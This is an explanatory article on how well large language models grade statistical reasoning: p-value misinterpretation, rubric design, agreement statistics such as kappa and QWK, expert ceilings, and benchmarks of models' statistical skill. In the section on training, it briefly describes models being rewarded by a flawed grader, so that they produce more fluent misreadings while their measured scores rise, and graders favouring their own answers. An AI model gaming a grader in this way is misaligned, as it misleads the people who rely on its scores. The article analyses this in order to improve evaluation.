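# How reliably large language models judge statistical reasoning and grade reasoning steps

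## What it means for a model to grade statistical reasoning

An LLM grader, or LLM judge, is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that scores or labels an answer written by a person or another model. Statistical answers are awkward to grade because they can reach the right decision and still contain a false statement about what the data mean, and the false statement often reads well.

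A student compares reading scores in two groups of children, one of which used a new workbook. The null hypothesis is that the workbook makes no difference to the average score. The student runs a t-test, a standard procedure for comparing two averages, gets a p-value of 0.03 and writes: "Since 0.03 is below 0.05, I reject the null hypothesis. There is only a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true." The decision to reject is right, but the last sentence misinterprets the p-value.

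*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), issued by the American Statistical Association, describes a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The student's 3% is therefore calculated on the assumption that the workbook does nothing. It is P(result at least this extreme | null hypothesis), but the student has read it as P(null hypothesis | result). Converting one to the other requires more information. Suppose researchers test 1,000 workbooks, of which 900 do nothing. About 27 of those 900 (3%) will still give a p-value of 0.03 or less. If 63 of the 100 useful workbooks do too, then 27 of the 90 results at that level, or 30%, come from workbooks with no effect. This is ten times the student's figure, though the exact percentage depends on the numbers assumed.

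The mistake is common. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists it first among the 25 misreadings it corrects. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 surveys of how people read such results and reports widespread misunderstanding, even in groups with substantial statistical training.

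A grader that checks only the final answer gives this student full marks, but one that checks the reasoning should not. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) stress in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that a correct answer does not imply correct reasoning. Examiners have long made the same distinction. College Board's *AP Statistics Sample Student Responses and Scoring Commentary* (2025) contains the marking scheme for a question much like the workbook example. The question comes from an exam in introductory college-level statistics that American students can take in secondary school. Markers rate each part essentially correct, partially correct or incorrect. In the part on the test decision, they lower the rating by one level if the candidate misinterprets the p-value. Elsewhere in the question, they may ignore an arithmetic slip if the candidate shows correct work.

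The sample marking guides in College Board's *AP Statistics Course and Exam Description*, which takes effect in autumn 2026, go further in the same direction. On one question, a candidate who writes only the correct answer, 0.62, earns nothing, while one who writes out the right sum but miscalculates it as 0.61 earns the point. Yet the guide's hypothesis-test question lists no deduction for a misread p-value. The correct mark therefore depends on the scheme, since the workbook student might lose credit under the 2025 scheme and keep it under the newer one.

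### What a statistical argument contains

The student made an error in interpretation. It could have come earlier, in the assumptions about the data, the choice of method or the computation, and any one of these steps can be wrong while the others are right.

Assumptions are the hardest to check. Greenland and colleagues write that every method of statistical inference depends on a web of assumptions about how people collected the data, analysed them and chose which results to present. The p-value tests all of these together, so a small p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false or that some other assumption is. Suppose the student had measured twenty unrelated outcomes and reported reading scores because only their p-value was below 0.05. If the workbook has no effect, the chance that at least one of twenty independent tests gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.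 Every line of the written answer up to the decision could then be correct, but the evidence would still be close to worthless. Wasserstein and Lazar call p-values reported after such selection "essentially uninterpretable". A grader that has only the written answer cannot discover the other nineteen tests and can at most note that the student never mentions how many there were.

A candidate can also choose the wrong method and make no other mistake. In the 2025 exam question, a researcher randomly splits 100 children into two groups of 50, and candidates must explain why a two-sample t-test fits this design and a paired test does not. A paired test needs a meaningful link between each child in one group and a particular child in the other, as with twins. A candidate who paired the children arbitrarily could still calculate the paired test correctly and describe its result in proper language.

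One of the student answers that College Board publishes with that question shows a failure of computation alone. The question asked students to calculate Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a pooled standard deviation, and then say how much the difference mattered in practice. The student used standard deviations where the formula needs variances and got the wrong value of d, but interpreted that value correctly and received credit for the interpretation.

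The workbook student's mistake is not the only way to misinterpret a result. A large enough sample can give a tiny p-value for an effect too small to matter, and a writer who calls that effect important has made a mistake that redoing the calculations won't reveal.

A marker can check a line of arithmetic almost entirely from the lines above it, but checking statistical reasoning also requires knowledge of the study. *Mathematics, Statistics, and Teaching* (1997) illustrates this with monthly counts of people accused of witchcraft in Essex County, Massachusetts, in 1692. The example involves almost no mathematics, but making sense of the waves of accusations requires knowing which towns the accused lived in. A column in Amstat News (2018) separates uncertainty from what it calls ambiguity, which covers whether the analyst chose the model before or after trying several, whether the data come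 from an experiment, and whether some other explanation would fit as well. It concludes that "Uncertainty is easy; ambiguity is hard." The newer College Board guide likewise gives only one of the ten points for the hypothesis test to the test statistic and p-value. The other nine cover the variables, the procedure, the hypotheses, the population, the conditions for the test, the decision and its justification.

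### What a grader returns and what it has to work with

The most familiar verdict is a score. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) mark statistical answers with a rubric (a list of marking criteria) that weights the correctness of the final answer at 40%, the step-by-step explanation at 35%, and interpretation and reasoning at 25%. If the workbook student scored 5, 4 and 1 out of 5 on these, the weighted total would be 3.65. Another student with a small numerical slip, a thinner explanation and a sound interpretation could score 4, 3 and 4, which also gives 3.65. A reader who saw only the totals could not tell which student had misunderstood p-values.

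Separate right/wrong labels keep that information. A grader may label each reasoning step, meaning each numbered part of a solution that a marker can judge on its own, or answer yes or no to each item of a rubric. The grading prompt in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines the two. Its rubric items describe steps the student should take, pitfalls to avoid or approaches that earn a bonus, and the grader reports whether each item applies and at which step. An item reading "treats the p-value as the probability of the null hypothesis" would directly identify the workbook student's error, but only if someone had included it in the rubric.

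In first-error identification, the grader only has to find the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the task formally for mathematics. Given a problem and a solution with steps s₀, …, sₙ₋₁, the grader outputs an index i from {−1, 0, …, n − 1}, where −1 means that every step is correct. If the student states the hypotheses in step 0, computes the p-value in step 1, rejects the null hypothesis in step 2 and adds the remark about the 3% chance in step 3, the right output is 3. The task stops at the first error because the steps after it are hard to label. If a solver writes x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may contain no new mistakes and still not lead to the correct answer.

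*ProcessBench* counts missing conditions and justifications as errors, alongside mathematical, logical and conceptual ones. These omissions are hard to locate in statistical work because a condition the student never checked has no line of its own, and two careful markers could reasonably assign the omission to different steps.

A grader can also compare two answers and state a preference. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of this pairwise form, along with single-answer scoring and grading against a reference, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They expected scores to shift more than preferences when the judge model changes, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, since n answers make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For marking statistics, pairwise comparison has the further drawback that one answer still wins when both misread the p-value.

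Researchers mostly use two kinds of model to judge individual reasoning steps. A critic model is a general language model prompted to examine a solution and describe its errors. A process reward model is trained, usually on labelled steps, to give each step a numerical score.

The difficulty of these tasks depends on what the grader receives. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes the usual options. A grader given only the question and the answer has to do the statistics itself. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that cannot tell whether an answer is right may also judge the reasoning unreliably.

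A reference solution, which is a correct worked answer, gives the grader something to compare against, but it can mislead the grader when a problem has more than one good solution, as statistical problems often do. In the ten-point hypothesis test above, the reference solution pools the two samples to estimate the standard error and gets z = 2.91 and p = 0.0036. A candidate who leaves the samples unpooled gets z = 2.93 and p = 0.0034 and also earns the point, but a grader that matched numbers against the reference solution would mark that candidate wrong.

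A rubric settles such cases in advance, along with others that statistical knowledge alone cannot settle. For example, the same guide accepts "two sample z-test for population proportions" as the name of the procedure but gives no credit for "two-sample z-test".

### Where the grades go

Many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, now rely on LLM graders for answers that no simple program can check. A grader that is equally generous to every model inflates the scores but may leave the ranking intact, while one that is more generous to some models changes the ranking. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) set out to measure one such bias, a grader's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models.

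Developers also use grades to train other models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each and gradually produces more of whatever earned a high reward. An undetected grading error does more harm here than in a benchmark, because training repeatedly rewards the answers that benefit from it. If the grader passes confident misreadings of p-values, training pushes the model to write more of them, and its measured scores rise as it does. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which models come to satisfy their own preferences without getting better at the task. Rewarding only correct final answers avoids the need to judge reasoning, but it gives full reward to correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

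Students are often the people least able to dispute their grades. A student whose misreading is marked correct will probably carry it into the next course, and one who loses marks for an unusual but valid method may abandon that method. Nagarkar and colleagues name statistical education as an application, along with checking research methods and data analyses.

AI tools are already being used to check research. On 14 October 2026 Google released Deep Review, which flags mathematical errors, logical gaps and unsupported claims in technical documents. Earlier pilots gave feedback on more than 15,000 manuscripts, according to *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors* (Buntz, 2026). Google DeepMind and the publisher Springer Nature are developing a tool for peer review, according to *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (Times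 Higher Education, 2026). An error that such a tool misses may be published with more credibility than it would otherwise have had, since authors and editors can point to a clean check. False alarms also create work, because a person has to read and judge each one.

### Kinds of evidence

The simplest way to test whether a model can grade statistical reasoning is to have it solve statistical problems itself. If it fails, its grading is doubtful, at least without a reference solution. A model that passes may still grade poorly, because finding the flaw in someone else's argument is a different task from producing a sound one.

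Researchers can test a model's grading more directly by having the model and experts mark the same answers and comparing the marks. They should judge the model's agreement with the experts against how well the experts agree with one another. High overall agreement can still hide the most important failure, which is missing faulty reasoning behind a correct decision. If 5 answers in 100 reach the right decision but misread the p-value, a grader that misses all 5 errors and marks the rest correctly still agrees with the experts on 95 answers.

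Other studies use solutions in which experts have marked the first wrong step, or whole proofs that experts have scored. These test whether a grader can find an error and judge how much it matters, but they seldom show why it missed one. To learn why, experimenters change one step in a sound solution and check whether the grader's verdict changes. Because the rest of the solution stays the same, they can attribute a change in the verdict to the altered step. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones people and models make on their own.

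Testing a grader on research papers with known errors comes closest to real use, but false alarms are hard to count because a complaint that nobody has raised before may be either wrong or a real error that the reviewers missed.

Most research on grading single steps and proofs uses mathematics. Its findings should carry over best to the computations and derivations in a statistical answer, where errors are visible in the text. They are a weaker guide to whether a model would notice an unsuitable test or an undisclosed selection of results, because the grader must also consider how the researchers ran the study.

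## How agreement between a model's grades and experts' grades is measured

Researchers who compare a model's grades with experts' grades for the same answers must decide what counts as agreement. The common statistics measure different things, so a model can score perfectly on one and badly on another.

### Marks on a scale

Suppose five students answer the workbook question. The experts give the answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, and an LLM grader gives them 3.5, 3.7, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.3. Let eᵢ be the experts' mark for answer i, mᵢ the model's mark and n the number of answers.

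Mean absolute error (MAE) answers the question of how far the model's marks are from the experts' on average:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |mᵢ − eᵢ|

The gaps here are 2.5, 1.7, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, so the MAE is 1.18 marks, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

Bias keeps the signs of the gaps and so shows whether the grader is generous or harsh overall:

Bias = (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − eᵢ)

Only the last gap is negative, and the bias is +0.9. A positive bias suggests leniency, but the average doesn't show which answers get the extra marks. This grader gives the weakest answer 2.5 marks too many and the strongest 0.7 too few. Subtracting 0.9 from all its marks would bring the bias to zero but still leave the weakest answer 1.6 marks too high. A study of leniency therefore needs to report bias separately for good and bad answers.

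Kendall's tau asks whether the two sets of marks put the answers in the same order. It takes every pair of answers and counts the pairs that model and experts order the same way (C) and the pairs they order in opposite ways (D):

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five answers make ten pairs, and if the model orders all ten as the experts do, Kendall's tau is 1. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.6 means the model and the experts order 80% of pairs the same way. Whole-number marks produce many ties, and a variant called tau-b adjusts the denominator for them. Spearman's rho, another common measure of ordering, is the correlation between the model's ranks and the experts' ranks.

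A teacher could rely on the model's grades to find the best of the five answers, but not to apply a pass mark of 3, because the model passes every student and the experts fail two.

This model's error can at least be corrected. Each of its marks equals 3.3 plus 0.2 times the experts' mark, so a teacher who knew this could recover the experts' marks exactly. Real marks never follow a formula this closely, but rescaling them can still correct part of the error. In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a study from the testing organisation ETS, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) point out that testers can reset the mean and spread of automated marks afterwards, but that this cannot improve the marks' correlation with human marks.

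### Right and wrong steps

Labels such as "correct" and "wrong" need different statistics from numerical scores. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when most steps are correct. If experts judge 90 of 100 reasoning steps correct and 10 wrong, a grader that passes all 100 agrees with them on 90% of the steps but finds none of the errors.

Cohen's kappa asks how much better the agreement is than chance would produce:

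κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. The experts call 90% of steps correct and the grader calls all of them correct, so pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Because pₒ is also 0.9, kappa is 0.

Balanced accuracy and balanced F1 ask how well the grader handles each kind of step, however common that kind is. Let a be the share of correct steps that the grader passes and b the share of wrong steps that it flags:

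Balanced accuracy = (a + b)/2

Balanced F1 = 2ab/(a + b)

For the grader that passes everything, a is 1 and b is 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, and its balanced F1 is 0. The ordinary F1 score treats one label as the target and ignores items that neither rater gives that label. With "correct" as the target, this grader's ordinary F1 is 0.95. *ProcessBench* reports balanced F1 as "F1", so readers have to check which version a paper uses.

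Now compare a second grader, which flags 8 of the 10 wrong steps but also 9 of the 90 correct ones.

| Grader and steps | Agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything; 90 correct, 10 wrong | 90% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second grader; 90 correct, 10 wrong | 89% | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Second grader; 50 correct, 50 wrong | 85% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Raw agreement ranks the useless grader first, while kappa ranks the graders correctly. But kappa also depends on how many steps in the test set are wrong. In the last two rows, the second grader passes 90% of correct steps and flags 80% of wrong ones, yet its kappa rises from 0.53 to 0.70 because the test set contains more errors. A kappa from a set with few wrong steps is therefore not comparable with one from a set with many.

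Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to kappa on this ground, and also see no need to correct for chance when the true labels are known. The second objection is weaker in grading, where the "true" label is usually just an expert's grade. Kappa remains a natural way to compare two experts when neither one's grades are treated as the true labels.

Their case for balanced accuracy rests on what happens when people use a grader to compare models. If a share x of a model's answers is really correct, the grader will pass a share y:

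y = ax + (1 − b)(1 − x)

The measured difference between two models' pass rates is therefore the true difference multiplied by a + b − 1. This factor is known as Youden's J and is a rescaling of balanced accuracy (J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1). For the second grader J is 0.7, so two models whose true pass rates are 10 points apart will appear 7 points apart. Solving the same equation for x gives a corrected pass rate. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, Collot and colleagues used each statistic to choose among three graders. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the grader that ranked models best in 75% of comparisons, against 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for ordinary F1. The simulation drew the graders' error rates at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, so these percentages may not hold for real graders. The derivation also assumes that a grader makes errors at the same rates on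 every model's answers. If a grader favours its own answers, that assumption fails, and the measured difference between two models can be larger than the true one or have the opposite sign.

Balanced F1 penalizes graders that are much more accurate on one kind of step than the other more heavily than balanced accuracy does. A grader that passes every correct step but flags only 20% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.60 and a balanced F1 of 0.33, while a grader that gets 60% of each kind right scores 0.60 on both. The two graders preserve differences between models equally well, but the first misses four out of five wrong steps, which matters more if it is used to check reasoning.

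For ordered marks, plain kappa is too blunt, because it counts a 6 against a 7 as just as bad as a 0 against a 7. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) asks how well two raters agree when large disagreements count for more than small ones. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, give the usual formula:

QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/(N − 1)²

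Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers to which the experts give mark i and the model gives mark j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, and N is the number of possible marks. On a scale from 0 to 7, a one-mark gap has a weight of 1/49 and a seven-mark gap has a weight of 1.

Suppose experts give seven proofs the marks 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a model marks each proof one point higher. The model never awards the right mark and its plain kappa is −0.14, but its QWK is 0.89. QWK is much lower for the grader that squeezed five students' marks into the range from 3.5 to 4.3. That grader ordered the students perfectly, but its QWK is 0.28 when the formula is extended to fractional marks.

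### When a test finds no difference

Some studies, including one by Nagarkar and colleagues, run a significance test such as Wilcoxon's on the difference between the model's marks and people's. Finding no significant difference does not show that the two agree.

The null hypothesis is that the marks do not differ systematically. A large p-value means that the data are compatible with this hypothesis, but a small sample is also compatible with many others. For the five students above, a paired t-test and a Wilcoxon test both give p = 0.19, although the grader awards nearly a full mark too much on average. A two-sided Wilcoxon test on five answers can never give a p-value below 0.0625, so it cannot detect a bias of any size at the 0.05 level. The 95% confidence interval for the bias, −0.7 to +2.5, is more informative because it shows that the grader could be anything from slightly harsh to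 very generous.

More answers would narrow the interval, but these tests would still detect only an overall tendency for the model to grade higher or lower than the experts. If the experts give five answers grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the model gives them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the differences cancel exactly and both tests return p = 1, even though the model has reversed the experts' ranking (tau = −1) and its MAE is 2.4. Repeating the pattern over a thousand answers would leave the p-value at 1.

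An equivalence test checks whether two sets of marks have nearly the same average. Researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say half a mark, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.5 and +0.5. The test compares only the averages, so they still need mean absolute error (MAE) or a weighted kappa to measure agreement on individual marks.

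*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for choosing an LLM judge for an automated coach for dental hygiene students before asking experts for their time. The procedure keeps a candidate on a given metric if its agreement with two commercial models is not distinguishable from those models' agreement with each other. The paper describes this outcome as "no difference detected, not evidence of equivalence". The wording matters because a smaller sample widens the confidence interval for the difference in agreement, which makes the interval more likely to include zero and the judge easier to keep.

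### High agreement with a kappa near zero

The grader that passed every step had a kappa of 0 because it was useless, but careful raters can also get a low kappa. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Sound reasoning in these cases goes through four steps, including checking whether the state's interference was lawful and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students compared the model's analyses with the court's own reasoning, recording whether each step occurred and rating how comprehensive it was.

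The students disagreed in only 11 of 240 cases about whether a step occurred. The study reports 97% exact agreement but a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.14.

Agreement corrected for chance is low because the students labeled nearly every step "present". The published averages imply that only 13 of their 720 labels were "absent". If those 13 labels had been scattered at random, any two students would have agreed 96.45% of the time. They agreed 96.94% of the time, so agreement corrected for chance is (0.9694 − 0.9645)/(1 − 0.9645), or 0.14.

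Raina and colleagues treat the low kappa as an artefact of this imbalance. It does not show that the students were careless, but the study provides almost no evidence on whether they could agree that a step was missing, which is the judgement that matters most in a grader. The same counts imply that there was no step that all three students called absent, and that in 9 of the 11 disputed cases only one student did. A program that always answered "present" would match 98% of the students' labels, the same rate as the best of the three LLM judges in the study.

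The remedy is to publish the full table of counts, or at least the agreement for each label, and to test graders on sets that contain enough errors.

### Consistent judges can be wrong

In the same study, the three judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) agreed with one another on comprehensiveness much more than the students did. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and suits ordered ratings, was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. Yet each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, with Spearman's rho between 0.16 and 0.33.

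Psychologists distinguish reliability (whether repeated measurements give the same result) from validity (whether they measure the intended thing). A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Raina and colleagues conclude that their judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation. The likely reason is shared bias, as DeShong and colleagues warn that judges with the same bias can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. A panel of models therefore gives little protection against an error that all of them make, such as accepting a fluently written misinterpretation of a p-value.

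GPT-5.5's results also show why relying on one statistic is risky. Its average rating of comprehensiveness was within 0.01 of the students', so it would look nearly perfect on bias alone, but its rho was only 0.33.

The weak correlations are partly due to noise in the students' average. If one student's ratings have a reliability of 0.09, a standard formula gives the average of three students a reliability of about 0.23. Even a judge that measured comprehensiveness perfectly would then be expected to correlate with that average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the study is strong evidence that agreement among models doesn't prove quality, and weaker evidence that these models judge legal reasoning badly. The annotators were also supervised students, not practising experts.

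### Single answers and averages

Agreement also depends on whether researchers compare marks for single answers or average marks over many answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) tested ten LLM agents on a simulated chemistry problem in which an agent proposes experiments to identify which of 20 mechanisms governs a reaction. Two LLM judges scored the agents' reasoning traces, the written record of their thinking, from 0 to 2. Two researchers with chemistry expertise independently scored 60 of the traces, six from each agent.

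One of the scores was for predictive reasoning, meaning how precisely a trace states what each candidate mechanism would lead one to observe. These are the correlations (Spearman's rho):

| Comparison | 60 single traces | Averages for 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and LLM judges | 0.590 | 0.862 |
| Expert 2 and LLM judges | 0.723 | 0.920 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 0.651 | 0.940 |

Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel. If the errors on six traces are independent, their average is typically about 2.4 times (√6) smaller than a single error, while the real differences between agents stay the same size. Errors that recur do not cancel, so if a judge overrates one agent's writing style on every trace, that agent's average will be too high by the full amount.

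The averages also rest on only ten agents, so the 95% interval around 0.862 is wide, from 0.46 to 0.99. Averaging does not always raise agreement. On another score, for how well a proposed experiment would separate the candidate mechanisms, the correlation between the two experts' scores was 0.727 on single traces and 0.596 on averages, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.91 for the averages. Kuroki and colleagues therefore call the evidence for that score less consistent, and they add that overlapping intervals do not establish equal agreement.

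The right-hand column is the relevant one for ranking ten models. A student can't tell from a paper that reports only averages whether a particular mark is fair, because that requires the left-hand column.

### The expert ceiling

The expert ceiling is the agreement that experts reach among themselves on the same items, and a model's figure means little without it. For example, the correlation of 0.590 on single traces should be compared with the 0.651 that the two chemists reached with each other. Ospanov and colleagues measured the ceiling for proofs from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad into which they had inserted errors. On 48 solutions marked from 0 to 7, two annotators gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark 85% of the time, with a QWK of 0.76. A model with a QWK of 0.75 on those proofs would agree with one annotator about as well as the other annotator did.

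"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word, because a grader can exceed it. In the table above, the second chemist agreed more with the LLM judges (0.723) than with the first chemist (0.651). Casabianca and colleagues use a formula that explains how this can happen. Let T be an answer's true score, the average it would get from an unlimited number of human raters, and let M be the machine's mark, H one rater's mark, and H₁ and H₂ the marks of two raters:

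Cor(M, T) = Cor(M, H) / √Cor(H₁, H₂)

A machine that predicted T perfectly would correlate with a single rater at √Cor(H₁, H₂). This is higher than the raters' correlation with each other because the machine's scores would add no random error. On one item from an English test for schoolchildren, two human raters correlated at 0.823, so the limit for a machine was 0.907. The automated marks reached about 0.90.

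A grader that beats the ceiling is therefore good at predicting the typical expert's grades, but it may still be wrong where experts are wrong. This is a practical concern in statistics, because a grader that matched the grades of experts who misread p-values would repeat their mistakes.

Measuring the ceiling, which is how closely experts agree with each other, requires at least two experts to mark the same answers independently, as large testing programmes routinely do. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that an automated engine alone marked about 72% of nearly 9.7 million written responses to the state's reading and language tests. Human raters marked a random sample of about 10% as a check, and some responses got a second human reading. For essays, the agency compares the engine's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with each other,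 using exact agreement, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and the difference in average marks. It also breaks down the engine's results by student group, because a good overall figure could hide poor marking for some pupils.

### The 0.70 convention

Educational testing has a rule of thumb that an automated grader is acceptable if its QWK or correlation with human marks is at least 0.70. Casabianca and colleagues trace it to a 2012 paper by Williamson and colleagues and explain that a correlation of 0.70 squares to 0.49, so the automated marks account for about half the variation in the human ones. This reasoning applies to QWK only when the two sets of marks have the same mean and spread, because only then are QWK and the correlation equal.

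Two further limits usually accompany the rule. The QWK between machine and human should be less than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans, and the average marks should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations. The first limit depends on how well experts agree with each other. On the olympiad proofs, experts reach 0.76, so this limit only requires a grader to score above 0.66, and the 0.70 requirement is stricter. If experts reach 0.95, the grader must score above 0.85, and one at 0.70 fails.

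Automated marks can pass all these tests and still predict true scores poorly. Casabianca and colleagues mention an item with a QWK of 0.86 and a difference in averages of only 0.01 standard deviations. For the same item, they calculated a proportional reduction in mean-squared error of 0.25, which means the machine's squared error in predicting the true scores was only a quarter lower than if everyone had been given the average mark.

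The 0.70 rule also does not account for the kind of mistake a grader makes. On a ten-mark question, a one-mark gap counts a hundredth as much as the largest possible gap. If a misread p-value loses a student one mark, a grader could miss every misreading and still easily clear 0.70. Ospanov and colleagues adopt 0.70 as a conservative lower bound for olympiad proofs but note that it is not a universal rule, and the threshold seems to support no stronger claim than that.

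### When experts disagree for good reasons

All these comparisons assume that each answer has one right mark. Suppose a rubric asks for "an appropriately cautious conclusion" and a student writes that the workbook "improves reading". Of ten experts, six give the conclusion 3 marks and four give it 4. All ten may consider either mark defensible and have had to choose one, or six may be convinced that only 3 is right and four that only 4 is. The recorded marks are the same either way, so they don't show whether an LLM grader that awards 4 has given a mark all ten experts would accept or one that most of them think is wrong.

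In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study rating indeterminacy, which occurs when the criteria allow more than one valid interpretation, so that a rater could reasonably consider several ratings correct. They propose asking raters for every rating they would accept, called a "response set", and comparing the model's ratings with that set. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, judges chosen by the usual one-rating method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

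An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proves that single ratings cannot reveal the underlying response sets unless the task is fully specified, meaning the instructions leave only one acceptable rating per item. Its simulations can also help in deciding how to spend a limited budget for experts. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested. One rating per item under fully specified instructions did as well as three under vague ones.

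When markers disagree on how to apply a statistics rubric, the first step is to find out why. If one marker overlooked a line, the markers can resolve the disagreement by talking. If the rubric was vague, its author can rewrite it, as College Board does when it rules on exactly which names for a z-test earn credit. Some disagreements will remain, for instance over whether a skewed sample of 25 is large enough for a t-test, and averaging handles these poorly. If half the experts give 2 because they reject the method and half give 5 because they accept it, nobody would defend the average of 3.5, yet a grader that awards it will appear the most accurate when measured by squared error.

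Response sets avoid this but can fail to detect a lenient grader. If the experts accept both 3 and 4 for many answers, a grader that always picks 4 for those answers stays within the set, even though it is more lenient than one that picks 3. Researchers who use response sets need to check whether the grader keeps choosing the highest accepted grade.

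## Tests of how well models solve statistical problems

A model grading without a reference solution is likely to mark down a student who chose the right statistical test if the model would have chosen the wrong one. How well a model does when solving statistical problems is therefore an indirect guide to how far to trust its grading.

### Choosing a suitable method

*Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduced StatQA, an early large test with 11,623 questions built from tables of real data. For each question, the model receives a description of a table: the column names, the number of rows, the type of data in each column and whether the values follow a normal distribution. The model must name the relevant columns and every statistical method that suits the question. It doesn't have to calculate anything, because software can do that once an analyst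 has chosen a method.

The researchers first picked a method and some columns as the answer, then had a program check that the data met the method's requirements, and finally wrote a question to fit, using templates that another model reworded. This made a large test practical, but it means the answer key follows fixed rules where statisticians might use judgement, for instance about how far data may depart from normality.

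On a representative subset of 1,163 StatQA questions, the best score for a model without extra training was 64.83%, by GPT-4o when given one worked example and a summary of when each method applies. With the question alone, it scored 44.23%. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, raised the much smaller LLaMA-3 8B from 23.56% to 77.13%. The training questions came from the same templates as the test questions, so part of this gain may come from learning how the program assigns answers. Nagarkar and colleagues also report that fine-tuning improved three small models' statistical problem-solving.

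Six postgraduate students also tried 117 of the questions. The three who were studying statistics scored 23.28% without reference material and 53.45% with it. These low scores suggest that the marking is strict. An analyst needs only one suitable test, but StatQA gives credit only for answers that list every suitable method and no others. GPT-4o's score of 64.83% therefore does not mean that it would pick an unsuitable test in a third of real analyses.

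The models and the students tended to make different mistakes. Suppose the question is whether scores vary more in one school than in another, and the scores are far from normally distributed. A model that got this wrong would typically recognise that the question calls for a test of variances but include the F-test in its answer, even though that test assumes normal data. Zhu, Du and colleagues call this an applicability error. The students more often chose a method for a different kind of question, such as a correlation.

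### Why exam scores understate what models know

In *Beyond Accuracy: A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models questions from four statistics exams, which ranged from secondary school to the first year of a doctorate. They sent each question separately, with no examples and no record of earlier questions. They scored the 73 multiple-choice questions and left 17 short-answer questions for a later study. Grok 4.3 did best, with 78.1% correct, and Gemini 2.0 did worst, with 54.8%.

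Several features of the test lower these scores. A model has to interpret an image, such as a histogram, to answer 24 of the 73 questions. Seven questions in the secondary-school exam depend on the result of an earlier question that the model never saw, so it could only guess or decline. Some of those seven may be among the unscored short-answer questions, however. McGee and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model wrote that it could not reach a conclusion or returned nothing.

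The last column of this table leaves out those two kinds of response and gives accuracy on the remaining questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No conclusion | Blank | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 78.1% | 21.9% | 0% | 0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 76.7% | 17.8% | 5.5% | 0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 24.7% | 1.4% | 0% | 75.0% |
| Claude 4.6 | 68.5% | 24.7% | 6.8% | 0% | 73.5% |
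| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 9.6% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 54.8% | 20.5% | 4.1% | 20.5% | 72.7% |

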